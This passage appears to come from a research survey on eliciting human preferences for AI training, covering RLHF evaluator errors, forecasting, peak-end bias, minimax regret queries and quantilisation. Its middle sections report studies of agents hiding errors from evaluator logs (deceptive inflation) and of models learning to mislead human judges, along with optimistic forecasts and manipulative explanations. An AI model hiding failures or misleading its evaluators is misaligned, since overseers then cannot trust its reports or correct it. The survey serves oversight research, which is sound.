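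Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that good decisions could have bad results. Without a special question, people's answers matched change in expected return 67.8% of the time and regret 65.9% of the time, so it remains unclear whether people judge results or decisions. Asking about "better decision-making" lowered the match with regret to 61.2%, though the drop wasn't significant. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" should have moved answers towards change in expected return, but by a second measure of fit it moved them significantly towards regret.

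Better-fitting answers usually led to better reward functions, but not always. People trained in partial return followed it closely, yet the reward functions learned from their answers led to good driving less often than those learned from the control group's answers. Few clips showed the van arriving early, so the answers again gave little information about whether it should arrive at all. Adding 50 computer-labelled pairs showing early arrivals improved the results.

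### Does this measure preferences or shape them?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing their underlying goals. That is plausible when they change the question. Someone who says which path had better immediate outcomes has answered a narrower question, and can still want the van to reach its destination. Every question affects people's answers a little, including "Which path do you prefer?", which leaves each person to decide how much the future should count.

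But the experiments couldn't have detected a change in people's own goals, because the researchers told everyone the van's goal. Some people also learned to follow a rule that they didn't fully accept. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained in partial return rated their agreement with their rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3. The instructions for partial return told people not to base their choice on how well the van was likely to do later. If a developer uses these answers, the AI has to predict later results itself.

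Training people to judge is riskier when nobody knows the right answer. In the delivery game, the researchers could calculate the right answer and correct people who got it wrong. A trainer who marks judgements about tact in an email as right or wrong has to rely on somebody's opinion of what is tactful, and trainees may learn that opinion along with the rule. So it is safer to tell people what to judge than to tell them which examples are better.

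What people see beforehand also affects their judgements. Dandekar and colleagues recommend calibrating evaluators by showing them a representative sample of what the AI currently does, so that they don't expect too much or too little of it. A developer could instead use a dishonest sample to hide failures and obtain more favourable answers, which Dandekar and colleagues call manipulation.

A developer can also ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that an AI can learn from judgements of outcomes that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements of decisions that it shouldn't buy the ticket.

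## How well can people estimate long-run expected utility?

To judge a choice's long-run value, an evaluator has to see what the AI did, predict what will follow and weigh the possible outcomes. For the blunt email, that means noticing that the assistant sent it, estimating the 30% risk and comparing a lost client with an interruption. People make systematic mistakes at each stage. AI systems could now do much of the predicting, but most of the evidence that they forecast well comes from questions that resolve within months.

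### Seeing what the AI did

A software agent may run hundreds of commands for one job, while the person rating it sees only a log or a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what ordinary RLHF learns from such a person. In one example, an agent must install a graphics driver and then a package called CUDA. Installing the driver is worth +1 and a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5, so a run with both is worth −4.

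If the log shows the error, the evaluator judges the run correctly. But the agent can add a few characters to its command that discard any error messages, and the log then shows only the driver. An evaluator who assumes that the agent never tried to install CUDA thinks this run is worth +1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this evaluator prefers it to the run with the visible error 99% of the time, so the reward model learns to reward hiding errors.

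A suspicious evaluator is harder to fool but can still reward an agent for hiding a failure. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −6, one point worse than a visible one, and the evaluator thinks there is a probability q that a silent log conceals a failure. They then value the silent run at 1 − 6q, which is more than the −4 they give a run with a visible failure as long as q is below 5/6. Even an evaluator who is 80% sure that something went wrong therefore rewards the agent for hiding it.

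A more suspicious evaluator can penalize the agent for skipping an installation that isn't worth attempting. If the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, the agent may do better to skip it. But skipping it also leaves a silent log, which an evaluator with q = 0.9 values at −4.4, so the agent gets a better rating by trying openly and failing. In a simulation with these probabilities, standard RLHF taught the agent to attempt the installation when it should have skipped it.

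Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that at least one of them must occur whenever training picks a policy that looks best to the evaluator but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same log. The main idea is short:

apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

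All four terms are averages over what the policy does. Training picks a policy with a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best policy, so the left side is larger for the picked policy. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the picked policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less. This holds even if the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### Working out what the evaluator believed

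A developer who knows what evaluators believe when they see a silent log can correct for those beliefs when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated evaluator in four small cases. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three, although they attribute one of the three to luck. The correction can't recover information that the feedback doesn't contain. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developer can't learn from the evaluator's answers how much worse the evaluator would consider the run with suppressed errors.

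People don't really assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people think in terms of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball". The return is then

G = Σ λᵢRᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and Rᵢ is how much the evaluator likes it. The evaluator's rating uses εᵢ, how strongly they believe the feature is present, in place of λᵢ. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that the hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of it. For those clips, λ was 0 and ε was 1. Ordinary training rewards the hand for being in front of the ball. A developer who knows ε can conclude that the evaluator likes grasping, and reward real grasps.

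Like bootstrapped return, this separates what people want from what they mistakenly believe, but it deals with beliefs about the past rather than the future. It fails if the evaluator always believes two features occur together, because the ratings then don't show which one they like. The developer also needs a good model of people's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

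### Evaluators who approved more wrong answers

Even an evaluator who has all the evidence may not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, with the passage in front of them. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. People earned more for correct judgements.

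Wen and colleagues compared judgements of 250 outputs for each task before and after RLHF. For the reading questions, they tried one reward model trained for the task and one trained on general chatbot comparisons.

| | Change in approval | Incorrect judgements | Wrong answers that people approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
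| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. People spent slightly longer on the programs after training, 558 seconds instead of 540, so laziness doesn't explain the results. The programs had become harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluator wrote. When the researchers trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

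However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the training code and found serious problems. The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading questions became unanswerable for the model. The reward models were not given the passages, so they had no way to check answers against them. Training could therefore improve only how convincing the arguments sounded. In the programming task, the code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

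Chandna and colleagues retrained a newer model with the general reward model and the full passages. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with people or retrain on the programming task.

These problems make the experiment weak evidence about what RLHF normally does. They matter less for what it shows about evaluators, who had the passages and still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

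### Predicting what follows

Good evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce because a proper experiment takes at least ten years to give results, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, forecasters also estimated the chance that borders would change.

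The researchers scored each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists also beat a formula that was given the actual rate of such changes in each period. On borders, specialists did no better than the others, at 0.097 versus 0.092. Errors grew with time on both subjects, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

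So people can sometimes forecast accurately decades ahead, but expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee it. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they gave quick answers in steps of 10%. Tetlock and colleagues also chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Judging what a choice is worth is harder, because an evaluator needs a forecast for each option and must also predict how the AI will behave later.

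Repeated small risks are a particular problem. If a habit of the assistant's carries a 1% risk of losing a client each week, the risk over two years is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴ ≈ 65%

If a 1% risk is repeated every week for 104 weeks, someone who adds up the weekly risks gets 104%, and someone who averages them gets 1%. Tetlock and colleagues describe both shortcuts and note that people tend to underestimate how fast risk builds up. An evaluator who underestimates this will be too tolerant of an AI that takes the same small risk every day.

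### Weighing how long something lasts

When rewards add up over time, an extra minute of pain always makes an episode worse. People's judgements often don't follow this rule. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. One trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other began the same way but lasted 30 seconds longer, while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one. In a second version of the experiment, 24 of 37 did.

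The same paper describes a study of patients who rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later judgements of the whole procedure depended mainly on the pain at its worst and at the end. The procedures lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on these judgements. Doctors and nurses who judged the patients' pain showed the same pattern, so using an observer's judgement instead doesn't solve the problem.

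In another study, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They considered the sequence 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. Summing gives the opposite order:

| | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of rewards | −15 | −19 |
| Average of the worst and last moments | −8 | −6 |

An AI trained on such judgements could improve its rating by adding a mildly unpleasant ending. Asking for comparisons doesn't prevent this, since the students in the cold-water experiment were already making one.

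People may simply value a better ending, in which case the sum is the wrong model of what they want. Kahneman and colleagues reject this explanation for the cold-water experiment. They think that no student offered a towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep their hand in the water. They didn't test this, but the students gave no reason for wanting the extra pain. Most also didn't mistake the longer trial for the shorter one. They knew how long each trial had lasted but didn't use that knowledge, which suggests that an evaluator might do better with a reminder of the durations.

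Later results are mixed about the details. In *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or one with a less painful period added at the end. Patients who had the longer procedure rated the whole experience slightly less unpleasant (4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9). A meta-analysis by Alaybek and colleagues, *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (2022), found that duration had almost no effect on people's judgements, but that the average of all the moments predicted those judgements about as well as the worst and last moments did. In *A Test of the Peak-End Rule with Extended Autobiographical Events* (2008), Kemp and colleagues found that the worst-and-last rule, adapted to pleasant experiences, didn't predict especially well how students remembered their holidays.

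How a question is asked also affects how much people consider duration. Ariely and Loewenstein argue that people asked how bad an experience was may think the question is about intensity, or may compare the experience only with others of the same length. People paid more attention to duration when the researchers' questions made these interpretations less likely. A developer who wants duration to count should therefore ask about it directly.

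### Weighing numbers and gambles

Whitfill and Slocum's labellers put prices on better responses, and such prices are useful only if they rise with the size of the benefit. They may not, and the best-known evidence is from *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), in which Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

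Taken literally, these answers imply a value of 4 cents per bird in the first group and about 0.04 cents in the last. Suppose an AI uses the answers as utilities and has to choose between saving 2,000 birds for certain and a 50% chance of saving 200,000. The first option has an expected utility of 80 and the second has 44, so the AI picks the first, although the second saves 50 times as many birds on average.

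Not every survey has this problem. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, lists more than 30 studies in which people offered significantly more for larger benefits. But a statistically significant increase can still be too small, such as a tenth more money for twice the benefit, and lead an AI to the wrong choice. A small increase isn't always a mistake, though, because the second of two similar benefits may be worth less to someone than the first.

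Economists have a standard way to measure utility without asking for it directly, which is to ask about gambles. It comes in two versions that should give the same answer:

1. What sure amount is as good as a 50% chance of $200? Suppose someone says $80. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $200 has a utility of 1, then $80 has a utility of 0.5.
2. What chance of winning $200 is as good as $80 for certain? To be consistent, the same person has to say 50%.

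In *Probability versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) found that people's answers to the two questions differ systematically. When the prizes were gains, people tended to demand a higher chance of winning in the second version. One explanation is that they treat the sure $80 as already theirs, so the gamble feels like a risk of losing it.

If the person above says 65%, one method gives $80 a utility of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.65. The first value implies that an AI choosing between $80 for certain and a 60% chance of $200 should gamble, while the second implies that it should take the $80. Repeating either question wouldn't settle which value is right. The AI could treat the answers as evidence that the utility is between 0.5 and 0.65, but it would then need another way to make this choice.

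### Leaving the predictions to AI

One response to these difficulties is to have an AI predict the outcomes and ask people only how good each one would be. AI forecasts have improved enough to make this plausible. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.935). A year earlier, they had led by 20 points. People still took the top four individual places. The choice of AI system also matters, since a team of all 274 AI forecasters finished 12 points behind the professionals.

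The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from July 2026. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to using this old baseline, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has a financial interest. Wilson's comparison avoided the problem by using people and AI systems from the same season, and it also found them close.

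Forecasts of elections or company results don't directly show what would happen if an AI took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and newer results aren't available yet. Even a correct answer to such a question can mislead. Suppose half of all blunt emails go to annoyed clients, 50% of whom leave whatever the email says, and half go to contented clients, 10% of whom do. Then 30% of the clients who receive a blunt email leave, but none of them leave because it was blunt. To choose well, the assistant needs to know what effect the email would have.

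Researchers at the institute are studying this with a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Forecasts of an AI's effects in the real world are much harder to check, especially when small errors matter. If the true risk of losing a client is 8% and the AI estimates 4%, the user will send the blunt email, although asking first is better at any risk above 5%. After 25 emails, the user would expect to have lost one client at 4% or two at 8%, too small a difference to reveal the error. After 200 emails, the expected losses are 8 and 16 clients. A company that sends thousands of emails can check its forecasts this way, but nobody can do so in time for a single plan whose effects take ten years to appear.

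The forecasts also have to come from a system that isn't rewarded when people like them. If an AI earns reward when people approve its plans, and people rely on its forecasts to decide, then training rewards optimistic forecasts. This is another case of deceptive inflation, in which the AI misrepresents future outcomes instead of the log. A developer could instead train a separate forecaster and score it only on accuracy. But people carry out only the plans they approve, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts for rejected plans were right. Carrying out a few randomly chosen rejected plans would help where mistakes do little harm. Showing people simulated consequences before they judge a plan relies on the same forecasts.

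Even with perfect forecasts, people would still have to weigh the outcomes, and they might ignore how long an effect lasts or how many people or animals it affects. A person could instead say how bad one minute of pain is, or how good it is to save one bird, and the AI could multiply by the number of minutes or birds. This prevents duration and scope neglect, but it assumes that every minute and every bird counts equally. That assumption seems reasonable for birds, but it fails for a user who doesn't mind one interruption a day and is furious at the fifth. That user would have to tell the AI so separately.

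## What can an AI do with bounds on expected utility instead of exact numbers?

Someone who can't put an exact number on a plan can often say it is worth at least a certain amount. After a few such answers, the AI has a range for each plan. It then needs a rule for choosing a plan based on these ranges and a way to decide what to ask next. Decision analysts have studied both problems for decades, and alignment researchers have applied similar ideas to scores that people trust only for familiar behaviour.

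### What one answer rules out

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, use gambles to define the scale for bound queries, with the best possible outcome worth 1 and the worst worth 0. The question "Is this rental car worth at least 0.7?" then becomes a choice between that car for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best car and a 30% chance of the worst. Anyone who prefers the certain car values it at 0.7 or more. Hershey and Schoemaker found that people answer gamble questions inconsistently, but here people only have to judge whether the car's value is above or below 0.7.

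The AI can ask about plans in the same way. If a plan leads to outcome o with probability P(o), then "this plan is worth at least b" means

Σ P(o) × U(o) ≥ b

The AI knows the probabilities and is trying to learn the utilities, so each yes-or-no answer gives it a linear constraint on the utilities. Each possible utility function can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per outcome. Each question splits this space along a flat boundary, and the answer determines which side the AI keeps. The utility set consists of the points that remain after all the answers.

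One answer can therefore settle questions about other plans. In the blunt email example, suppose that a delivery without trouble is worth 1, and the user says that sending the email is worth less than 0. With a 30% risk that the client leaves,

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × U(client leaves) < 0, so U(client leaves) < −2.33

If another client has a 40% chance of leaving, the AI can work out without asking that sending that client a blunt email is worth less than 0.6 − 0.4 × 2.33 ≈ −0.33.

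This works only if the user and the AI use the same probabilities. If a user thinks the risk is 5% and values the bad outcome at −9, they would value sending at 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 and say it is worth at least 0. An AI that puts the risk at 30% would then wrongly conclude that the bad outcome can't be worse than −2.33. Stating the probabilities in the question prevents this mistake.

### Choosing between ranges

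Suppose an AI has three plans and knows only the lowest and highest value each could have. Learning one plan's value would give it no information about the others.

| Plan | Lowest value | Highest value | Greatest possible regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 60 | 90 − 40 = 50 |
| B | 25 | 90 | 60 − 25 = 35 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 90 − 50 = 40 |

An AI that maximizes its worst-case value picks C, which is worth at least 50. Boutilier and colleagues prefer minimax regret, which picks the plan that could fall short of the best alternative by the least. B could fall short by at most 35, if B is worth 25 and A is worth 60. The other plans could fall short by more, so the rule picks B.

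The AI can now ask, "Is B worth at least 50?" If the user says yes, B's greatest regret falls to 60 − 50 = 10, and the AI picks B. If the user says no, C's greatest regret falls to 60 − 50 = 10, and the AI picks C. Either answer reduces the greatest possible regret from 35 to 10. Asking about 60 would be even better in this case, because a "yes" would prove that B is the best plan and a "no" would still leave C with a greatest regret of 10.

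Ranges alone can exaggerate regret when plans have something in common. Suppose two plans both finish a report worth between 10 and 50, and one of them also saves an hour worth 5. The time-saving plan is then worth 15 to 55 and the other 10 to 50, so the ranges alone suggest that the time-saving plan could be worse by as much as 35. But it is better by 5 under every utility function in the set, so its regret is zero. An AI can calculate this if it keeps the whole set of utility functions. It can also use comparisons, because "A is better than B" is a linear constraint, just as a bound is.

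Critics of minimax regret have long pointed out that adding a plan the AI won't choose can change its choice. Suppose the AI could also choose a plan D worth between 0 and 80. D's greatest regret is 90, so the AI won't choose it. But adding D raises B's greatest regret to 80 − 25 = 55, while C's stays at 40, so the AI switches from B to C.

Some critics prefer to give each utility function a probability and pick the plan with the highest average. If every value in each range is equally likely, plan B has the highest average, 57.5. Boutilier and colleagues reply that good probabilities for people's utility functions are hard to find, and that a high average doesn't help a user who gets a bad result. They mention procurement clients who wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they might be forgoing, even when they were unlikely to lose much.

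Minimizing the greatest possible regret can make an AI too bold, although other critics call the rule too cautious. Suppose a plan is worth anywhere from −1,000 to 2,000, and doing nothing is worth 0. The greatest possible regret is 1,000 for the plan and 2,000 for doing nothing, so the AI goes ahead. It takes the risk partly because nobody has set a tighter upper bound on the plan's value. Where harm would be irreversible, a developer might do better to first rule out plans whose worst case falls below a set minimum, then use regret to choose among the rest.

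### How many questions does it take?

Boutilier and colleagues tested bound queries on simulated customers who always answered correctly. In a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and about 62 billion combinations, the greatest possible regret started at about 18% of the best car's value. It fell to under 2% on average after 80 questions and was almost zero by 160. In a house-buying problem with about 48 million combinations, the greatest possible regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

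They made this manageable by assuming that a car's utility is a sum of terms, each of which depends on a few attributes. The system asks about one term at a time, and what it learns applies to every car that has the same values for those attributes.

The order of the questions matters a lot. A good method is to take the car that the system currently recommends and the rival that would cause the most regret, and ask about the midpoint of the widest range among their parts. This works better than asking about the widest range overall, which wastes questions on combinations that nobody can supply. In the car-rental problem, the calculations took 83 seconds per question, but the questions were almost as useful when the researchers stopped the calculations after five seconds.

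Few people would answer 80 questions to hire a car, though they might for an expensive or dangerous decision. Real people also make mistakes. *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2010) studied 40 people using a system that helps students find rented accommodation. It examined whether people understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether the system found good homes. Judging a flat takes much less foresight than judging an AI's long plan, so even good results there wouldn't show that the method works for such plans.

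### Bounds on rewards

An AI that can predict the consequences of its actions can ask about single rewards instead of plans. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use questions of the form "Is the reward for taking action a in state s at least b?" The value of a policy is

V = Σ f(s, a) × r(s, a)

where f(s, a) is how often the AI can expect to take action a in state s, counting later occasions for less. Value is again linear in the unknown numbers, so a bound on one reward limits the value of every policy that collects it.

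To choose a question, the AI multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the recommended policy or its strongest rival collects that reward, then asks about the reward with the largest product. It doesn't ask about rewards that neither ever collects, because they can't affect the regret between the two policies.

Regan and Boutilier tried this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the AI found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and after fewer than 100 it could prove that its policy was optimal. By then, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always halving the widest range cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. An AI can therefore find the best policy while still being very uncertain about the user's rewards.

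Another test problem involved a system that shares computing resources between two servers. It had 900 combinations of state and action, but the regret method brought regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of them. When policies and questions were chosen by the worst case instead, the questions covered about 68% of the combinations and the results were less good. In the random problems, the regret method even gave better worst-case guarantees than the worst-case method after the first few questions, because its questions were more useful.

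The simulated users again gave perfect answers. Regan and Boutilier warn that real people may confuse a reward with long-run value, and their method doesn't correct for this. In the email example, interrupting the user has a reward of −0.5, but asking first has a long-run value of 0.5. A user who is thinking ahead might say that interrupting has a reward of at least 0. The AI would then have no reason to limit interruptions.

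The same answer would be correct if the AI had asked about the whole plan, but the user would then need foresight that people often lack. As a compromise, Regan and Boutilier suggest showing people a summary of the events that each policy can be expected to cause. For example, an assistant might ask its user to choose between 20 interruptions a month with no lost clients and no interruptions with three lost clients. The user then only has to weigh the results, because the AI has already made the forecast.

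### When a bound is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the true utility function is still in the utility set. Suppose B is worth 30 but the user says it is worth at least 50. The AI picks B and calculates that its regret is at most 10. If A is worth 60, the actual regret is 30.

More bound queries won't reveal the mistake, because the AI only asks about values inside the current range. Boutilier and colleagues note that, for this reason, their users can never contradict themselves. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it also removes the most obvious sign of a mistake.

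A developer can allow for mistakes by adding a margin. If the AI treats "at least 50" as "at least 45", B's greatest regret after a "yes" is 15 instead of 10. The AI can also repeat important questions in another form and widen the range if the answers conflict. When a user can't decide, Boutilier and colleagues suggest treating the two options as close in value.

But people can also be undecided between options that aren't close. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that people are sometimes torn between goals they can't trade off, and that an AI making high-stakes decisions should leave the options unranked in those cases. A hospital system, for example, may have to weigh how long patients live against how well they live. Eckersley suggests that the AI could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better option,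 but admits that none of these is ideal. An AI that uses minimax regret always picks an option, so it should also report how much regret remains.

### Scores that are reliable only for familiar actions

Sometimes an AI has an exact score for every action, but people have checked the scores only for ordinary behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an AI that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. Profit is a reasonable score for what human traders normally do, since they rarely crash the market, but it could be a terrible one for a strategy that no trader would think of.

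Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, proposed a method called quantilisation for this situation:

1. Start with a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each action in familiar behaviour, such as a human trader's.
2. Rank the actions by score.
3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference distribution.
4. Choose among them at random, keeping their relative probabilities the same.

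At q = 1, the AI imitates the trader. At a smaller q, it pursues the score harder, but no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the trader. If the trader does something disastrous one time in 10,000, an AI with q = 0.1 does it at most one time in 1,000. Its expected harm is at most ten times the trader's, even if nobody has thought of that kind of harm. As Carey explains in *When to use quantilization* (2019), Taylor proved that no other method with the same 1/q limit gets a higher expected score.

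This protection depends on how safe the reference distribution is. If human traders would crash the market 10% of the time, a limit of ten times that rate would let the AI crash it every time.

### Deriving quantilisation from a utility set

Quantilisation is also the best choice for an AI that maximises its worst case over a particular utility set. Let U(a) be the score of an action, V(a) its true worth and ν(a) its reference probability. Suppose people know only that the average error is at most ε when actions come from the reference distribution:

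Σ ν(a) × |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ ε

The utility set contains every V that satisfies this. Now let μ(a) be the probability with which the AI takes each action. The best μ follows in four steps:

1. All the error could fall on one action, whose true worth would then be ε / ν(a) below its score.
2. This would lower the AI's average result by μ(a) × ε / ν(a).
3. The loss is greatest for the action whose probability the AI has raised most relative to the reference. The AI can therefore guarantee an average of E[U] − ε × max(μ(a) / ν(a)).
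4. If that ratio can be at most k, the AI gets the highest average score by giving the top actions k times their reference probability until the total reaches 1. That is quantilisation with q = 1/k.

For example, if ten actions have scores from 1 to 10, each has a reference probability of 0.1, and the average error is at most 0.5, then one action could be overrated by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 points.

| The AI draws evenly from | Average score | Greatest loss from error | Guaranteed average |
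| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The top action only | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The top two | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| The top three | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| The top four | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| All ten | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Drawing evenly from the top three gives the best guarantee, 7.33. Always taking the top action guarantees no more than copying the reference behaviour does. The right amount of caution depends on the error limit. If it were below 0.1, the AI should always take the top action, and if it were above 4.5, the AI should draw from all ten.

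One example of an infrafunction is a rule that scores a whole distribution over actions by its worst case over a set of utility functions. Such rules can make an AI want to randomise. An ordinary utility function never does, because the average of several actions can't be better than the best of them, so an AI that randomises could improve its score by always taking the best one. In the example, the top three actions guarantee only 5, 4 and 3 individually, but randomising among them guarantees 7.33, so an AI with this goal has no reason to rewrite itself as a plain maximiser.

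*Infrafunctions Proofs* extends the result to other kinds of error. If people can bound the average squared error, the AI should raise an action's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 7, it would take the actions scored 8, 9 and 10 with probabilities of 17%, 33% and 50%. If people can bound the error on every action that the reference distribution includes, the AI can take the highest-scoring of those actions. The author derives these best distributions informally, at "a physics level of rigor".

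The guarantee holds only on average over the AI's random draws. If the action scored 10 is really worth 5, an AI drawing from the top three still takes it a third of the time. That is acceptable for a thousand small trades, but the AI draws only once for a single irreversible decision. Some readers of the infrafunction work were uneasy about requiring randomness for this kind of caution, though they had no obvious replacement.

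### Who knows how large the error is?

One critic objected that the infrafunction result assumes the hardest part, a limit on the average error. The critic argued that with such a limit, even an ordinary quantiliser wouldn't choose a plan that builds a harmful maximiser, because that plan would need to have a very low reference probability.

A developer who estimates the average error by having people judge a random sample of familiar actions can miss rare, large errors. Suppose the score overrates one action in 10,000 by 5,000 points. That action adds 0.5 to the average error, but a sample of 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of missing it. If people can judge actions only by carrying them out, they will also have to carry out some of the dangerous ones.

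The reference distribution can also cause problems if it gives even a little probability to plans such as "build another AI that maximises this score". Those plans may score so highly that they make up most of the top fraction, and the quantiliser would then often delegate the task to an AI that lacks its safeguards.

The same critic suggested teaching the AI some simple, conservative boundaries from a few examples or general descriptions. Crossing a boundary would reduce the lower bound on a plan's value. Suppose one plan has a lower bound of 9 but crosses a boundary by using a type of trade that nobody has tried, and a familiar plan has a lower bound of 8. If the penalty is 3 points, the unfamiliar plan's bound falls to 6 and the AI prefers the familiar one. Developers could set a small penalty for some boundaries and a very large one for others without changing the reference distribution.

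The boundaries could apply to states of the world or to the AI's own actions. If the AI loses points whenever the world enters an unfamiliar state, it has a reason to stop people from doing things that would cause one, such as inventing something new. Boundaries on the AI's own actions largely avoid this problem, but they may miss an ordinary action with unfamiliar consequences. The suggestion is only a sketch, and the AI would still have to learn boundaries that remain reliable while it searches for high-scoring plans.

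### Repeated choices

Quantilisation gives a weaker guarantee when an AI makes many choices in a row. If it quantilises each of ten steps at q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as the reference does. The total expected harm is still at most ten times the reference's if the choices are independent and each does its own separate harm. But ten trades that each look harmless could crash a market together, and the guarantee then limits that risk only to 10¹⁰ times the reference's, which is practically useless.

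The AI could instead draw complete plans and quantilise those, which restores the limit of ten. But it would then need a good way to sample complete plans from the reference distribution, where excellent long plans may be extremely rare.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has developed a version for Markov decision processes, in which the hidden harm depends on the states that the AI visits. The AI maximises

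average reward − η × (greatest ratio of visits)

where η is the limit on the reference policy's average hidden harm. The ratio compares how often the AI and the reference policy visit each state. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a state and the AI spends 5%, the ratio for that state is 5. Kosoy proved that a computer can find the best policy efficiently. The method controls harm over long sequences, provided that the harm really does add up state by state.

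Kosoy has also suggested quantilising over short periods and using the person's assessment at the end of each one. In chess, the AI would look for a few moves that lead to a position the person considers good but would have needed luck to reach. Repeating this could produce much better play than the person's, though not as good as a program that simply tries to win. One critic worried that many of the strongest moves lead to positions that people misjudge. Kosoy replied that the AI would aim for what the person considers good at the end of each period, not for a distant goal of its own. This limits how far the AI can pursue such a goal, but it makes the results depend heavily on the person's judgement.

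### Questions that people can't answer, or that do harm

Bound queries assume that the user can answer and that asking does no harm. Kosoy's proposal for dialogic reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what to do by questioning its user, drops both assumptions. In a simple model, the AI can take an action, which gives a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game. It can also ask a question first and attach an explanation. The user may answer with a number or be unable to answer, or the question may be so harmful that the game ends with a reward of 0. For instance, the explanation might manipulate the user.

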